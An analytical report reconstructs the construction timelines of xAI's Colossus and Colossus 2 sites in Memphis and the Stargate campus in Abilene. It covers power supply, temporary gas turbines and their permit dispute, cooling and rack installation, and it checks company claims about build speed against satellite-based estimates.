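Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's public utility, held a meeting about the project on 10 August 2024. Its slides, *Community Q&A on xAI* (MLGW, 2024), show a substation near the factory with 8 MW immediately available, a 16-inch gas main, and a 20-inch water main with room for another 2 million gallons a day. The gas main may have mattered as much as the factory building, because it could fuel turbines once xAI had paid for an 8-inch tap (MLGW, 2025). Without a gas main nearby, the turbines would have needed a new pipeline or constant fuel deliveries by truck. The factory is also across the street from a 1.1 GW gas power plant, as Lockwood notes, so high-voltage lines must have been close.

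The crews who started around 24 April could therefore go straight to the interior, and had about 70 days to prepare the first hall before the first rack arrived. Gwen Fisher of the Greater Memphis Chamber told the local television station WREG that on 3 March xAI was asking to be running by 1 June. Even the first small training job started 51 days after that date. Fisher also said that MLGW's ability to provide electricity secured the deal, although the utility could deliver only about 4 percent of what 100,000 H100s would need at full load.

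### The slow job: a grid connection

A customer who wants 5 MW or more from MLGW must first pay for a study of whether the new load would endanger other customers' supply. Above 100 MW, the board of TVA, the federal power agency, must also vote on the request, Memphis Flyer reported. After that, someone has to upgrade the lines and build a substation.

xAI split the job in two. On 9 July 2024 MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told the city council that the utility would raise the existing substation's capacity to 50 MW by 1 August, at a cost of $760,000. xAI would build a second substation for 150 MW by 2025. The first step was below TVA's threshold, and MLGW's study found that 50 MW would not affect other customers. Fifty megawatts is enough for about 25,700 H100s (at a PUE of 1.4), almost exactly one of the four halls. It isn't clear that xAI ever received it, however. MLGW's May 2025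 update lists only 8 MW from the old substation, so either the extra 42 MW was a stopgap that ended when the new substation opened, or it never came into use.

The council probably did not vote to approve a service agreement at the July meeting, although the infrastructureresearch newsletter says it did. Sink (2024), MLGW's general counsel, told TVA's board three weeks later that the council did not need to approve the request. She also wrote that xAI had chosen to build the substation itself and that MLGW would own its portion afterward. Because xAI built it, the company did not have to wait for the utility's construction program. MLGW agreed to repay xAI about $24 million through monthly credits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, called this a subsidy, while Sink said revenue from xAI's electricity use would offset the cost.

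xAI reportedly built the substation in 97 days. Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, an article by a data center services company, compares this with a usual 2.5 years, and infrastructureresearch gives 12 to 18 months for a substation that MLGW builds. The newsletter also says that xAI finished in August 2024, which would put the substation inside the 122-day build. Better evidence contradicts that date:

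- MLGW's slides of 10 August still label the substation "Future (2025)".
- In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the first 150 MW was not yet available and that xAI was running temporary generators.
- Epoch AI saw the cables almost connected in a satellite image of 6 March.
- Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) gives 1 May as the day of the connection.

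The construction work may still have taken 97 days. But the connection came 296 days after McGowen's briefing, so construction would account for only about a third of the wait.

TVA's vote came in the middle of this period, on 7 November (Saad, 2024, *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*). Opponents had asked the board to refuse. The Southern Environmental Law Center, in *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request* (2024), pointed out that TVA had written in 2023 that western Tennessee needed more generation to keep voltages stable, and argued that the agency had to study the environmental effects before it agreed. TVA's chief executive, Jeff Lyash, thought it could only set conditions. "We have an obligation to serve, so our answer will always be yes," he said (LPM, 2024). The main condition was that xAI cut its consumption when demand on the grid is high.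 E&E News, in *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power 'world's largest supercomputer'*, called the vote the last major regulatory hurdle for the 150 MW, but the connection came 175 days later.

### Turbines and batteries

xAI did not have to go through any of this for its turbines, because they were "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of the utility's connection. MLGW says it has no authority over such equipment. A mobile turbine arrives on a trailer with its generator attached, and crews connect it to gas and to the site's own electrical system.

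| Date | Grid power | Gas turbines on site |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2024 | 8 MW | At least 16, with 105 MW |
| 26 August 2024 | 8 to 50 MW | At least 18, with about 100 MW |
| March 2025 | 8 to 50 MW | 35, with 422 MW |
| 1 May 2025 | 150 MW | xAI begins removing those for the first phase |
| 2 July 2025 | 150 MW | County issues a permit for 15 |

The June figures come from a letter to Musk by Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee and a critic of the project. If they are right, xAI had more than 100 MW of turbines on site three weeks before the first rack probably arrived. The August count comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center's *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), which relied on satellite images and photographs. It identified four 16 MW turbines and at least 14 smaller ones, reportedly 2.5 MW each. Three more were on site but did not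 seem to be running.

The claim that 100,000 GPUs were online on 2 September could be true in the sense that all of them were installed and switched on, but it is doubtful that xAI had the electricity to run them all at full load. The whole facility would need about 195 MW for that. A week earlier, the turbines and the grid together could supply 108 to 150 MW, enough for about 55,000 to 77,000 H100s at full load. The three idle turbines could have covered the difference if they were 16 MW models. Average consumption would also be lower than the full load, at 117 to 156 MW, based on Epoch AI's usual figure of 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

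By March 2025 electricity was less scarce. The 35 turbines in the aerial photographs had a capacity of 422 MW, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. At a PUE of 1.4, the enlarged cluster of 200,000 GPUs needed about 389 MW, so xAI could have run it on the turbines alone.

Training is a difficult load for any generator because thousands of GPUs stop and start together at every step. A turbine cannot change its output that quickly, but batteries can absorb the surplus during a pause and return it afterward, so xAI did not have to find a power source that could follow the swings by itself. It used Tesla Megapacks, container-sized batteries that each deliver 1.9 MW and cost about $1.1 million, according to Hardiman and Surrett's *MLGW could buy Tesla megapacks from xAI for grid resiliency*. The Greater Memphis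 Chamber's May 2025 announcement mentions 150 MW of them, or about 79 units. The Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* gives a total of more than 240 installed, perhaps because it includes those for the second phase. It is unclear when the first ones started working, so they may have helped less during the 122-day build than in the months that followed.

The Chamber also argues that the turbines protected Memphis by keeping these swings off the public grid during early tests. This is a real benefit, but xAI would have needed the turbines anyway because so little grid power was available. The Chamber promotes the project and is careless with dates. The same page says Colossus went live on 8 August 2024, "122 days after the announcement", but the announcement was 64 days earlier.

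### Cooling, racks and cables

The permanent cooling design combined a closed loop of chilled water with evaporative towers outside. Large towers need foundations, pipes and a lot of water, while a mobile chiller arrives with its compressor, fans and controls already assembled, so crews only have to connect hoses and electricity. Introl repeats a claim that xAI leased about a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. The claim is second-hand and hard to check, but satellite images support the general idea. In September 2025, Epoch AI saw xAI removing air-cooled chillers and adding large cooling towers. The last chillers were out of use by February 2026, about 17 months after the cluster was declared online.

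Changing the cooling system may have temporarily reduced the site's usable capacity. Epoch AI's estimate fell from 276,000 H100e in July 2025 to 209,000 in September and recovered in November, though a third substation that was not yet connected could also explain the drop. xAI put off an $80 million plant that would supply recycled wastewater for cooling. According to Pallone, the company paused construction in April 2026, and the mayor of Memphis later said that work might not resume until March 2027.

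Supermicro and Dell each supplied about half of the racks. A rack with eight servers draws about 82 kW, far more than ordinary air cooling can handle. Each Supermicro rack has a pumping unit at the bottom that circulates liquid through the servers, and a heat exchanger in the rear door for the remaining heat. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes the rack, rather than the room, as the unit of design. The hall only had to supply power and cold water, so xAI did not need to install a data center's elaborate air handling in an old oven factory.

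Using racks like this also moves work from the site to the manufacturer. Suppose a team needs two days (an invented figure) to assemble a rack, check it for leaks and replace its faulty parts. The cluster's roughly 1,560 racks would then take about 3,120 team-days. Thirty teams in Memphis would need about 104 days, more than the 61 days xAI apparently took from first rack to full cluster. Manufacturers can start the same work at their plants while electricians are still preparing the halls. Some testing still has to happen on site, because transport can loosen parts and nobody can test the full network until it is built.

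The network was the hardest part to build off site. Each of the 12,500 servers has eight network cards for training and one for other traffic, which makes 112,500 connections, not counting those between switches. Over 61 days, that is more than 1,800 connections a day. With four separate halls, crews could finish one and hand it over for training while they cabled the others. Lockwood mentions a rumor that the halls were never designed to run as a single system. This contradicts Musk's description of one network for all 100,000 GPUs. If the rumor is true, xAI built four clusters of 25,000 GPUs and avoided the hardest part of the cabling.

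### The critical path, drawn twice

In the ordinary sequence, racks arrive in a building that already has permanent power. With the actual date of xAI's grid connection and its own speed at installing racks, the critical path would have been:

Construction start → 372 days → grid connection → 61 days → 100,000 GPUs (433 days)

As built, it was:

Construction start → 70 days → first rack → 61 days → 100,000 GPUs (131 days)

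The difference is 302 days, or about ten months. xAI saved 61 of those days by installing racks before the grid connection was ready and 241 by running them on other power sources. Factory-built racks and rented chillers are not counted separately because they are why the two remaining steps were so short.

| Case | What sets the finishing date | Days to 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing building, racks wait for the grid | Grid connection, then racks | 433 |
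| Existing building, racks installed during the wait | Grid connection | 372 |
| New building, turbines | Construction | About 365 |
| Existing building, turbines | Interior work, then racks | 131 |

The third row is a rough figure based on Abilene, where contractors delivered each building in under a year. Comparing it with the second row shows that xAI would have needed about a year with only the factory or only the turbines.

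The 372 days might be too high an estimate for a project without turbines, because without them xAI would have had more reason to hurry the substation. Even so, it could not have had the full 150 MW before TVA's vote, 197 days after construction started. The estimate might also be too low, because xAI built its own substation, while many developers have to wait for the utility to build one.

### Turbines without permits

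The Southern Environmental Law Center asked the Shelby County Health Department for xAI's air permits in July 2024. The county replied on 1 August that it had no applications for the address and no notes of any meeting about the project. A source close to xAI then told a local newspaper that the company could run the turbines "by right for 364 days".

That phrase seems to refer to an exemption in the Clean Air Act for "nonroad engines", a category meant for movable equipment, which can escape permit rules if it stays in one place for less than a year. The center argued that the exemption did not apply. The law's definition excludes engines covered by certain federal emission standards, which apply to turbines that burn more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour. The 16 MW turbines burn about 155 million. The center estimated about 25 million for the smaller ones, though it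 could not confirm the model. On this reading, xAI needed a permit before it installed the turbines.

The health department accepted that the temporary turbines were exempt but, according to Pallone, did not explain which exemption applied. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. When the center objected that there were 35 turbines on the site, the department answered that the temporary ones were not relevant to that application, Memphis Flyer reported. The mayor said that only 15 were running. Thermal images from April showed nearly all the turbines on the site giving off heat, according to the NAACP, the civil rights organization that later threatened to sue xAI.

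xAI's position was that its temporary units were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws", as Fortune (2025) quoted the company in June 2025. By then, even the 364 days had passed for any turbine that had been running since the previous June. On 2 July the county issued the permit, which required equipment to reduce emissions, and said that xAI had met all the applicable rules, the Tri-State Defender reported. Until then none of the turbines had had a permit or pollution controls, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*.

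The center appealed. In December 2025 the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, so the board did not decide whether the earlier turbines had been legal. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency wrote that it had always treated combustion turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources. This makes the center's reading the stronger one, though the statement came about 19 months after xAI installed the first turbines.

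### Money, the building and tolerant regulators

The county's tolerance of turbines without permits saved xAI roughly seven weeks to four months, assuming a permit would have taken 180 days, as xAI's later application did. Had xAI applied on 24 April 2024, it could have begun installing turbines on 21 October, 49 days after the cluster was supposedly complete. The turbines were actually there 82 days before that completion date. If xAI had needed the same 82 days after getting a permit, it would have finished the cluster on 11 January 2025. The estimate could be too high or too low, since the real application drew hundreds of objections, while an application for more turbines might have needed a stricter review. It also applies mainly to the last three halls, because if the 50 MW upgrade arrived on time, xAI could have trained on about 25,000 GPUs in August without turbines.

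The turbines, chillers, batteries and substation could be had for money, and most of them were cheap compared with the cluster's $5.3 billion capital cost. The Chamber puts the substation at $35 million, less than 1 percent of that. More than 240 Megapacks would have cost about $264 million, or 5 percent. If the hardware has a useful life of five years, leaving it idle for 241 days would have wasted about $700 million. A company with enough cash would therefore pay for temporary equipment even if it had to throw it all away afterward.

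A building like the factory is harder for another builder to find. Fisher called it one of the most sought-after buildings in the country. It was large and had gas, water and some electricity, and its landlord was looking for a tenant. Another builder also couldn't count on a county tolerating unpermitted operations, and even xAI had no guarantee that the tolerance would last. In 2021 the health department had ordered a cotton gin that was operating without a permit to shut down. A similar order in August 2024 would have left xAI with at most 50 MW, enough for about a quarter of its GPUs.

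## Stargate in Abilene, 2024 to 2026

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was built on open land, whereas xAI saved time in Memphis by starting with an empty factory. The first Abilene building took 483 days from land clearing to full operation, while xAI claims that the first phase of Colossus took 122 days. All eight Abilene buildings took about 884 days, or 29 months, if an estimate for the last two is right. The Abilene figures exclude work on a substation that was already on the site when clearing began.

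Lancium, an energy technology company, provides the land and the grid connection. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, develops the buildings and leases them to Oracle. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses the computing capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts the full campus at 824 MW of IT power, a capital cost of $31.2 billion, and about 1.02 million H100e, roughly ten times the first phase of Colossus.

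### What Lancium had ready

Mortenson, the contractor that built the first substation, says on its page *Abilene Data Center Development* that work on it started in May 2022, two years before the land clearing. The substation had a capacity of 200 MW and needed only a 300-foot span of cable to reach an existing transmission line. In the second half of 2024, Mortenson enlarged it using a large transformer from a nearby substation, which avoided the long wait for a new one.

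Design also started before the clearing. ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job* describes a March 2024 meeting in Crusoe's San Francisco office where about 25 people worked out the design and schedule. DPR Construction led the building work, and engineers from one of its subsidiaries had two weeks to produce structural designs good enough for ordering steel and less than six weeks to produce the detailed models. The steel reached the site within the first three months.

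Building 1's build time therefore depends on which of these events marks the start. The table uses Epoch AI's date for full operation, 26 September 2025.

| Start | Time to full operation of Building 1 |
|---|---|
| Work on the first substation, May 2022 | About 40 months |
| First design meeting, March 2024 | About 18 months |
| Land clearing, 31 May 2024 | 483 days (16 months) |
| Public announcement, 18 July 2024 | 435 days (14 months) |
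| First racks, June 2025 | 88 to 117 days |

The 40 months overstate how long the project took, because nobody was building a data center there for most of the first two years. But a builder who starts without a grid connection would need more than 483 days. Building a substation doesn't take very long. Mortenson had the first transformer of a much larger substation running about nine months after construction began. The steps before construction can take years, and Lancium had finished them by 2024. Crusoe (2024), announcing the project, said Lancium's role includes land acquisition, the grid connection and site engineering.

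If Building 1 had depended on the larger substation, which had no power until 19 December 2025, it would have started at least 84 days later than it did, with racks waiting since June. This is only a rough estimate of the time saved, because Crusoe would presumably have pushed for an earlier start on the substation, though it could not have been sure of getting one.

### Which dates are confirmed

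Company statements give only a few of the dates. Crusoe (2025) announced on 18 March that construction of six more buildings had begun. On 30 September, Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was running and that Oracle had begun delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips in June. Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told investors on 10 September 2026 that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been handed over to the customer (Constellation Research, *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*). Epoch AI's inferences are the only source for the date on which any single building came into full use.

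| Date | Event | Days since clearing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing for Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 | Epoch AI's date; Crusoe gives June |
| 18 March 2025 | Construction of six more buildings has begun | 291 | Confirmed by Crusoe |
| June 2025 | First GB200 racks | 366 to 395 | Confirmed by Crusoe, no exact day |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 fully operational | 483 | Inferred |
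| 24 December 2025 | Building 2 fully operational | 572 | Inferred |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 operational | 722 | Inferred, probably too early for one of them |
| 10 September 2026 | Six buildings delivered | 832 | Confirmed by Oracle as a latest date |
| 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 operational | 884 | Inferred |

The date for Building 1 is the date of a satellite image in which the building looked finished and the cars beside it were neatly parked, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Epoch AI combined this with Crusoe's announcement four days later and with its own judgment that three months were enough to install 50,000 GPUs. Crusoe mentioned only "early training and inference workloads", which do not require a full building. The 483-day figure could easily be wrong by a few weeks. The date of an earlier milestone, the first computing jobs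 on any part of the campus, is a little firmer because in a fact sheet of 23 September, Oracle (2025) described the campus as already up and running. Those jobs therefore started no later than day 480.

For Building 2, Epoch AI used the completion date that a state filing had given in advance. The images are consistent with that date, but they only place completion between late September, when the building looked unfinished, and 15 January, by which time it looked finished. McNevin wrote in *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* that both buildings became operational in September, which is hard to reconcile with the construction equipment in the image. The article also dates the first racks to early 2025, months earlier than Crusoe does.

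Oracle's figures suggest that Epoch AI's date for Buildings 3 and 4 is about a month too early for one of them. Magouyrk said that Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene from June to August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. That puts the previous quarter at about 69,000, enough for 1.4 buildings at 50,000 GPUs each. With the two buildings already running, that makes 3.4 of eight, or 42 percent. *From the Q4 earnings call*, Oracle's post about its results of 10 June, gives the same share of the campus as delivered. So if Oracle filled the buildings one at a time, the fourth was less than half full at the end of May. At the summer's average of about 1,400 GPUs a day, delivering that building's remaining 31,000 would have taken until about 22 June.

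The November date for the last two buildings is an extrapolation. On 24 March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 started operating in April, seven months after the September image, and added seven months to 24 March. But elsewhere in the same timeline, Epoch AI has Building 3 starting on 23 May, which would move Building 8 to about 18 November. Oracle's installation rate of 1,400 GPUs a day gives a similar date, since another 100,000 would take about 70 days, from the end of August to around 9 November. Early to mid-November is a reasonable estimate, though it assumes that Oracle had the chips and that Crusoe had finished the halls.

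### How the crews overlapped their work

Each building has four data halls and a central hall for utilities. According to ENR, a hall takes about ten months from the start of work until it has power. Building the four data halls one after another would therefore take more than three years. DPR and its partners instead worked in several halls at once and moved each crew on as soon as it finished its job. Crews went from the first hall to the third and from the second to the fourth.

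Repetition made this easier. The outer walls of each of the first two buildings used 672 factory-made panels of only four types. Crews put up 15 to 20 panels a day and enclosed each building in less than eight weeks. The electrical contractor, Rosendin, also left out the spare circuits that data center owners often ask for and seldom use. It had unusual freedom to do so because Crusoe had told the contractors to ignore how others built data centers.

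Racks arrived before the first building was finished. Lockwood, summarizing state filings, says the shell of Building 1 was completed in May 2025 and $140 million of interior work in September. Oracle was bringing in racks from June, so for up to three months its technicians were probably installing computers in some halls while electricians worked in others. xAI did the same with its four halls in Memphis, on a shorter schedule.

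Construction of the buildings overlapped even more. Work on Building 2 began in September 2024, three months after work on Building 1, and Crusoe had started on the other six by March 2025, when Building 1 was still six months from full operation. By the time Building 1 was running, Building 4 had a roof and Building 3 had some of its chillers. Crews put up the last structural steel on the eighth building while only the first two were in operation. McNevin cites a Crusoe post that says 7,000 workers were coming to the site every day, compared with 2,785 in ENR's count from July 2025.

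Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which would have had Building 4 running by late February 2026 at the latest. Oracle's post of 22 April implied that only the first two buildings were running, so Building 4 needed more than 208 days, and about 270 if the estimated start date of 22 June is right. Either the interior work was slower than usual or the crews were needed elsewhere.

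### Grid power and gas

Epoch AI considers the first substation enough for the first two buildings, which together need about 288 MW of facility power at full load. Its 200 MW is certainly enough for Building 1, which needs about 144 MW, but would fall short for both at full load unless the 2024 enlargement raised the capacity well above 200 MW, which Mortenson doesn't claim. By Epoch AI's usual assumption, the two buildings would use about 173 to 230 MW on average, so the shortage might have been small or seldom noticeable.

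Crusoe and Lancium pursued two sources of electricity at once for the rest of the campus. Mortenson began building a 1 GW substation in the second quarter of 2025, and Crusoe added a gas power plant. Lockwood dates the plant's application to January 2025 and puts its capacity at 360.5 MW, while ENR gives 340 MW. ENR describes the plant as meeting demand that the first substation could not cover, whereas Lockwood describes it as backup. Five turbines were in place by late September 2025, with five more under construction, and the plant looked complete on 24 March 2026.

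By then the gas plant was no longer urgently needed. Mortenson had the new substation fully running on 10 March, bringing the two substations' combined capacity to 1.2 GW. The campus needs about 1.15 GW at full load, so the grid could have supplied all eight buildings if the utility could deliver as much power as the substations could take. The plant may have helped earlier, when Building 2 was starting up, but it is unclear whether any turbines were generating then.

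The substation from 2022 supplied power to the first building before the new grid connection was ready, as mobile turbines did for Colossus. The gas plant, by contrast, was a permanent installation that took about as long to build as the grid connection beside it. Building the plant was still a sensible precaution, because in early 2025 nobody could know that the new substation would be ready in less than a year.

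### Targets and delays

Crusoe's targets were for buildings to be "energized", which makes them easier to meet than they sound. In May 2025, Crusoe (2025) expected to energize the first phase in the first half of that year and the second in mid-2026. Paul Hastings (2024), a law firm that advised on the financing, had also expected occupancy to begin in the first half of 2025.

| Target | Result |
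|---|---|
| Occupancy begins in the first half of 2025 | Met, if the first racks in June count as occupancy |
| First phase energized in the first half of 2025 | Met by Crusoe's account, but full operation came about three and six months later |
| Second phase completed in mid-2026 | Missed: 42 percent of the campus delivered on 10 June, 75 percent on 10 September |
| Another 35 percent of the campus delivered in the three months after June 2026 | Very nearly met, at 33 percent |

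Crusoe says that the first two buildings were energized within a year of the start. That may be accurate, but electricity can reach a building long before its halls are ready, and Building 2 was plainly unfinished in September, so the claim is little help in working out when OpenAI could train anything there.

Crusoe announced in March 2025 that the second phase would be *completed* by mid-2026. If that means the end of June and the last buildings came into use on 1 November, the campus was about four months late. Oracle was slow to acknowledge the delay. In early March 2026 it called reports of trouble at the site "false and incorrect" and said that everything beyond the first two buildings was on plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*. About six weeks later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) still listed only 0.3 GW of facility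 power as operating at Abilene, about a quarter of the planned total.

By June, Oracle was working to a later schedule. It planned to deliver another 35 percent within three months, according to The Next Web's *Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in a single year*, and the rest in the following quarter, ending in November, according to Dolphin Research's summary of the same call. On the September call, Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings.

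Some of the bad news about Abilene concerned a separate 600 MW expansion near the campus, which Oracle and OpenAI considered and then dropped, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*. That decision didn't remove any of the eight buildings, so it doesn't explain why they were late.

Neither Crusoe nor Oracle seems to have given a reason for the missed date. The best-documented difficulty was getting transformers. Mortenson could not get all five main transformers for the new substation in time, so it installed three temporary ones and planned to replace them by October 2026. This apparently worked, because the substation was at full capacity while most of the campus still could not use it. ENR also reported that the contractors had to swap some equipment, which could have caused a 154-day delay. They assigned 84 office staff to the changes and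 cut the delay to 28 days. That happened by the summer of 2025, so it can explain part of the wait for the first phase but probably not the four months in 2026.

The later delay seems to have occurred inside the buildings. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above on 24 March 2026, two weeks after the substation was ready, but had fewer cars parked outside than the first two. According to Oracle, they were still not operational a month later. Either the interior work and testing took longer than planned or the racks came late. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to customers across all its sites that summer, so a general chip shortage is unlikely for those months. A shortage remains possible for the spring, when deliveries at Abilene were only about half as large.

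### Sixteen months for a building and 29 for the campus

Building 1 took 16 months. Building 2 took 15 to 16, counting from September 2024, and Epoch AI gives Buildings 3 and 4 about 16 as well. The campus took nearly twice as long, mainly because Crusoe did not start all the buildings together:

291 days before Crusoe announced the start of the last six + 483 days, the time Building 1 took + 110 more days = 884 days

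The 291 days resulted from a business decision. Crusoe had mentioned an eventual 1.2 GW in its first announcement but at first ordered only two buildings. About six months into the project, it asked the contractors for eight because of strong demand, ENR reported. The customers' plans were changing too. Oracle had originally meant to lease the site to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*, before OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025. Some land clearing for the second phase may have started that month, since Epoch AI's 16 months for Buildings 3 and 4 would begin in late January. In that case, the first part of the sum is nearer 240 days and the last nearer 160.

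The 110 extra days are partly due to crews, chillers and racks reaching the last buildings after the earlier ones. At the summer 2026 rate, filling all eight buildings with 400,000 GPUs would take about 281 days even if every hall were ready at the same time. If Musk's date is right, crews at Colossus installed about 1,600 GPUs a day, which is not much faster, although each GPU at Abilene does the work of about two and a half H100s. Customer testing added very little time by the end. *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps* (Kovar, 2026) reported that Oracle had cut acceptance time to 24 hours.

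A developer with enough money, workers and chips could have started all eight buildings in mid-2024 and finished them in well under 29 months. It would have needed the 1 GW substation much earlier, and several thousand more workers at a time when the project was already recruiting from California to Maine. But OpenAI did not have to wait for the whole campus. Magouyrk told investors who asked about delays at other Oracle sites that big sites "don't all come online at once". Building 1 provided 127,000 H100e, more than the first phase of Colossus, when four of the other seven buildings were still more than 11 months from delivery or completion.

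## Colossus 2, 2025 to 2026

xAI was able to repeat its speed at a larger scale. At Colossus 2, its second site in Memphis, the first cluster had nearly three times the computing capacity of the original 100,000 GPUs and took 233 days from the first land clearing. After 472 days the site had slightly more capacity than the full Abilene campus, which needs about 884. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, gives much shorter times of 91 and 64 days for the first two clusters, but those counts leave out most of the preparation.

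### From warehouse to 946 MW

*xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) dates the start of the project to 7 March 2025, when xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet and two neighboring sites with 100 acres. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts land clearing beside the building a week earlier. Perhaps the seller let xAI's crews in before the sale closed.

| Date | Event | Days since clearing | Evidence |
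|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Land clearing | 0 | Satellite image |
| 7 March 2025 | xAI buys the warehouse | 7 | SemiAnalysis |
| July 2025 | First racks | 123 to 153 | Musk's post |
| 22 August 2025 | 119 chillers on site, for about 200 MW | 175 | Aerial or satellite image |
| 19 October 2025 | First cluster: 278,000 H100e, 239 MW of IT power | 233 | Image and SpaceX's figures |
| 6 April 2026 | 556,000 H100e, 490 MW | 402 | Image and SpaceX's figures |
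| 15 June 2026 | 1,112,000 H100e, 946 MW | 472 | Image and SpaceX's forecast |
| About 29 November 2026 | Grid connection | 639 | Musk and TVA |

The dates for the three clusters are when Epoch AI had evidence that each was ready, so any of them could have started some weeks earlier. Epoch AI's sizes for the first two are based on SpaceX's own figures. SpaceX gives 210 MW for the first cluster and 220 MW for the second, and Epoch AI multiplies these by its usual factor of 1.14 to get 239 MW for the first and 490 MW for the two combined. Epoch AI's images show that the site had about enough cooling for clusters of that size, but they are not a separate measurement of the computing capacity.

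The June figure of 946 MW is the weakest of the three. In its prospectus, SpaceX said only that it expected the next phase to add at least 220,000 GPUs and more than 400 MW. Epoch AI based its conclusion that SpaceX had added this capacity on the cooling equipment, which could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the turbines, which could support about 900 MW. Both are a little below 946 MW, and although the difference is well within the error of such estimates, 850 MW would be equally defensible.

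Epoch AI's estimate was still about 1.11 million H100e in early November, according to the Russian-language article *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). SpaceX's own figures are higher. In a 25 September post quoted in *SpaceX* (Heffernan, 2026), Musk counted 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, a quarter more than the roughly 440,000 behind Epoch AI's estimate. SpaceX also told investors that its computing capacity grew from 0.4 GW at the end of June 2025 to 1.4 GW a year later. That 1 GW increase, most of which must have been at Colossus 2, is somewhat more than the 830 MW of server power in Epoch AI's June estimate. But SpaceX calculates capacity by multiplying the number of installed GPUs by their power draw, so its figures include GPUs that may not have been running.

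### Why SpaceX says 91 days

The prospectus has one short passage on build times. In it, SpaceX (2026) claims that the original Colossus took 122 days and that the first cluster at Colossus 2, with about 110,000 GB200s, came online "even faster in 91 days". The second cluster, with 110,000 GB300s (a newer version of the chip), took 64 days. The passage does not define the starting point for any of these counts.

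SpaceX was very probably counting the 91 days from about the arrival of the first racks. Counting back 91 days from Epoch AI's date of 19 October gives 20 July 2025, which fits Musk's post that month showing racks in the building. The count can't have started when xAI bought the warehouse, because it would then have ended on 6 June, when the site had neither grid power nor turbines. Crews installed the first turbines from 1 August, according to the complaint in a lawsuit over them.

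Both dates could be a few weeks too late. SpaceX's computing capacity rose from 0.4 GW at the end of June 2025 to 0.6 GW at the end of September, an increase about the size of the first cluster. If crews had installed that whole cluster by 30 September, the 91 days began by 1 July. Either way, SpaceX's 91-day figure excludes the four to five months xAI spent buying the site, clearing land, installing chillers and preparing the halls.

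The 122 days for the original Colossus, by contrast, include nearly all the work on the building. The prospectus therefore compares the time taken for most of the construction with a period that probably covers only installing and starting the racks.

| | Colossus, first phase | Colossus 2, first cluster |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's count | 122 days | 91 days |
| Construction start to cluster online | 131 days | 233 days |
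| First rack to cluster online | About 61 days | About 91 days |
| GPUs | 100,000 H100s | 110,000 GB200s |
| Computing capacity | 100,000 H100e | 278,000 H100e |
| IT power | 139 MW | 239 MW |
| IT power added per day of construction | 1.06 MW | 1.03 MW |

The first cluster at Colossus 2 took longer to build than the first at Colossus 1, by either method that counts build time the same way for both. It was also bigger, and xAI added IT power at almost the same daily rate at both sites. xAI added more computing capacity per day at Colossus 2 mainly because the chips there were newer.

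Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. They counted xAI's build as finished in August, when the chillers were in place, about two months before Epoch AI's date for when the cluster began running. The nearest match to Colossus 2 in Abilene is the first two buildings together, which had 206 MW of IT power after 572 days. xAI took 233 days, well under half as long, though it bought an existing building while Crusoe had to construct its own.

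### The gigawatt claim

In a post on 17 January 2026, Musk called Colossus 2 a gigawatt cluster and promised that it would reach 1.5 GW in April. According to 3DTested, Epoch AI replied two days later that the site had about 350 MW of cooling capacity, too little to run 550,000 GPUs at full power even in winter. At SpaceX's ratio of about 2 kW per GPU, 550,000 GPUs would need roughly 1.2 GW of IT power, more than three times the site's cooling capacity.

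Even if the cooling capacity was twice Epoch AI's estimate, it would have been only 700 MW. The turbines provide a separate check. According to the complaint in the lawsuit, the Mississippi plant that supplied the site had at least 495 MW of turbines installed by 18 December. SemiAnalysis put the plant's capacity at 0.4 GW in January. The site had no other large source of electricity, so it could not have been running at a gigawatt.

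Some later reports give January 2026 as the date Colossus 2 started working, apparently because of Musk's post. October 2025 is more likely, because if the 91 days had ended on 17 January, they would have begun on 18 October, about three months after racks were in the building.

Colossus 2 also missed the April target. On 6 April the site had 490 MW of IT power, or about 690 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. Facility power probably passed a gigawatt between then and 15 June, so Epoch AI's January forecast of May was about right. Epoch AI's earlier forecast of February, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, was at least five weeks too early.

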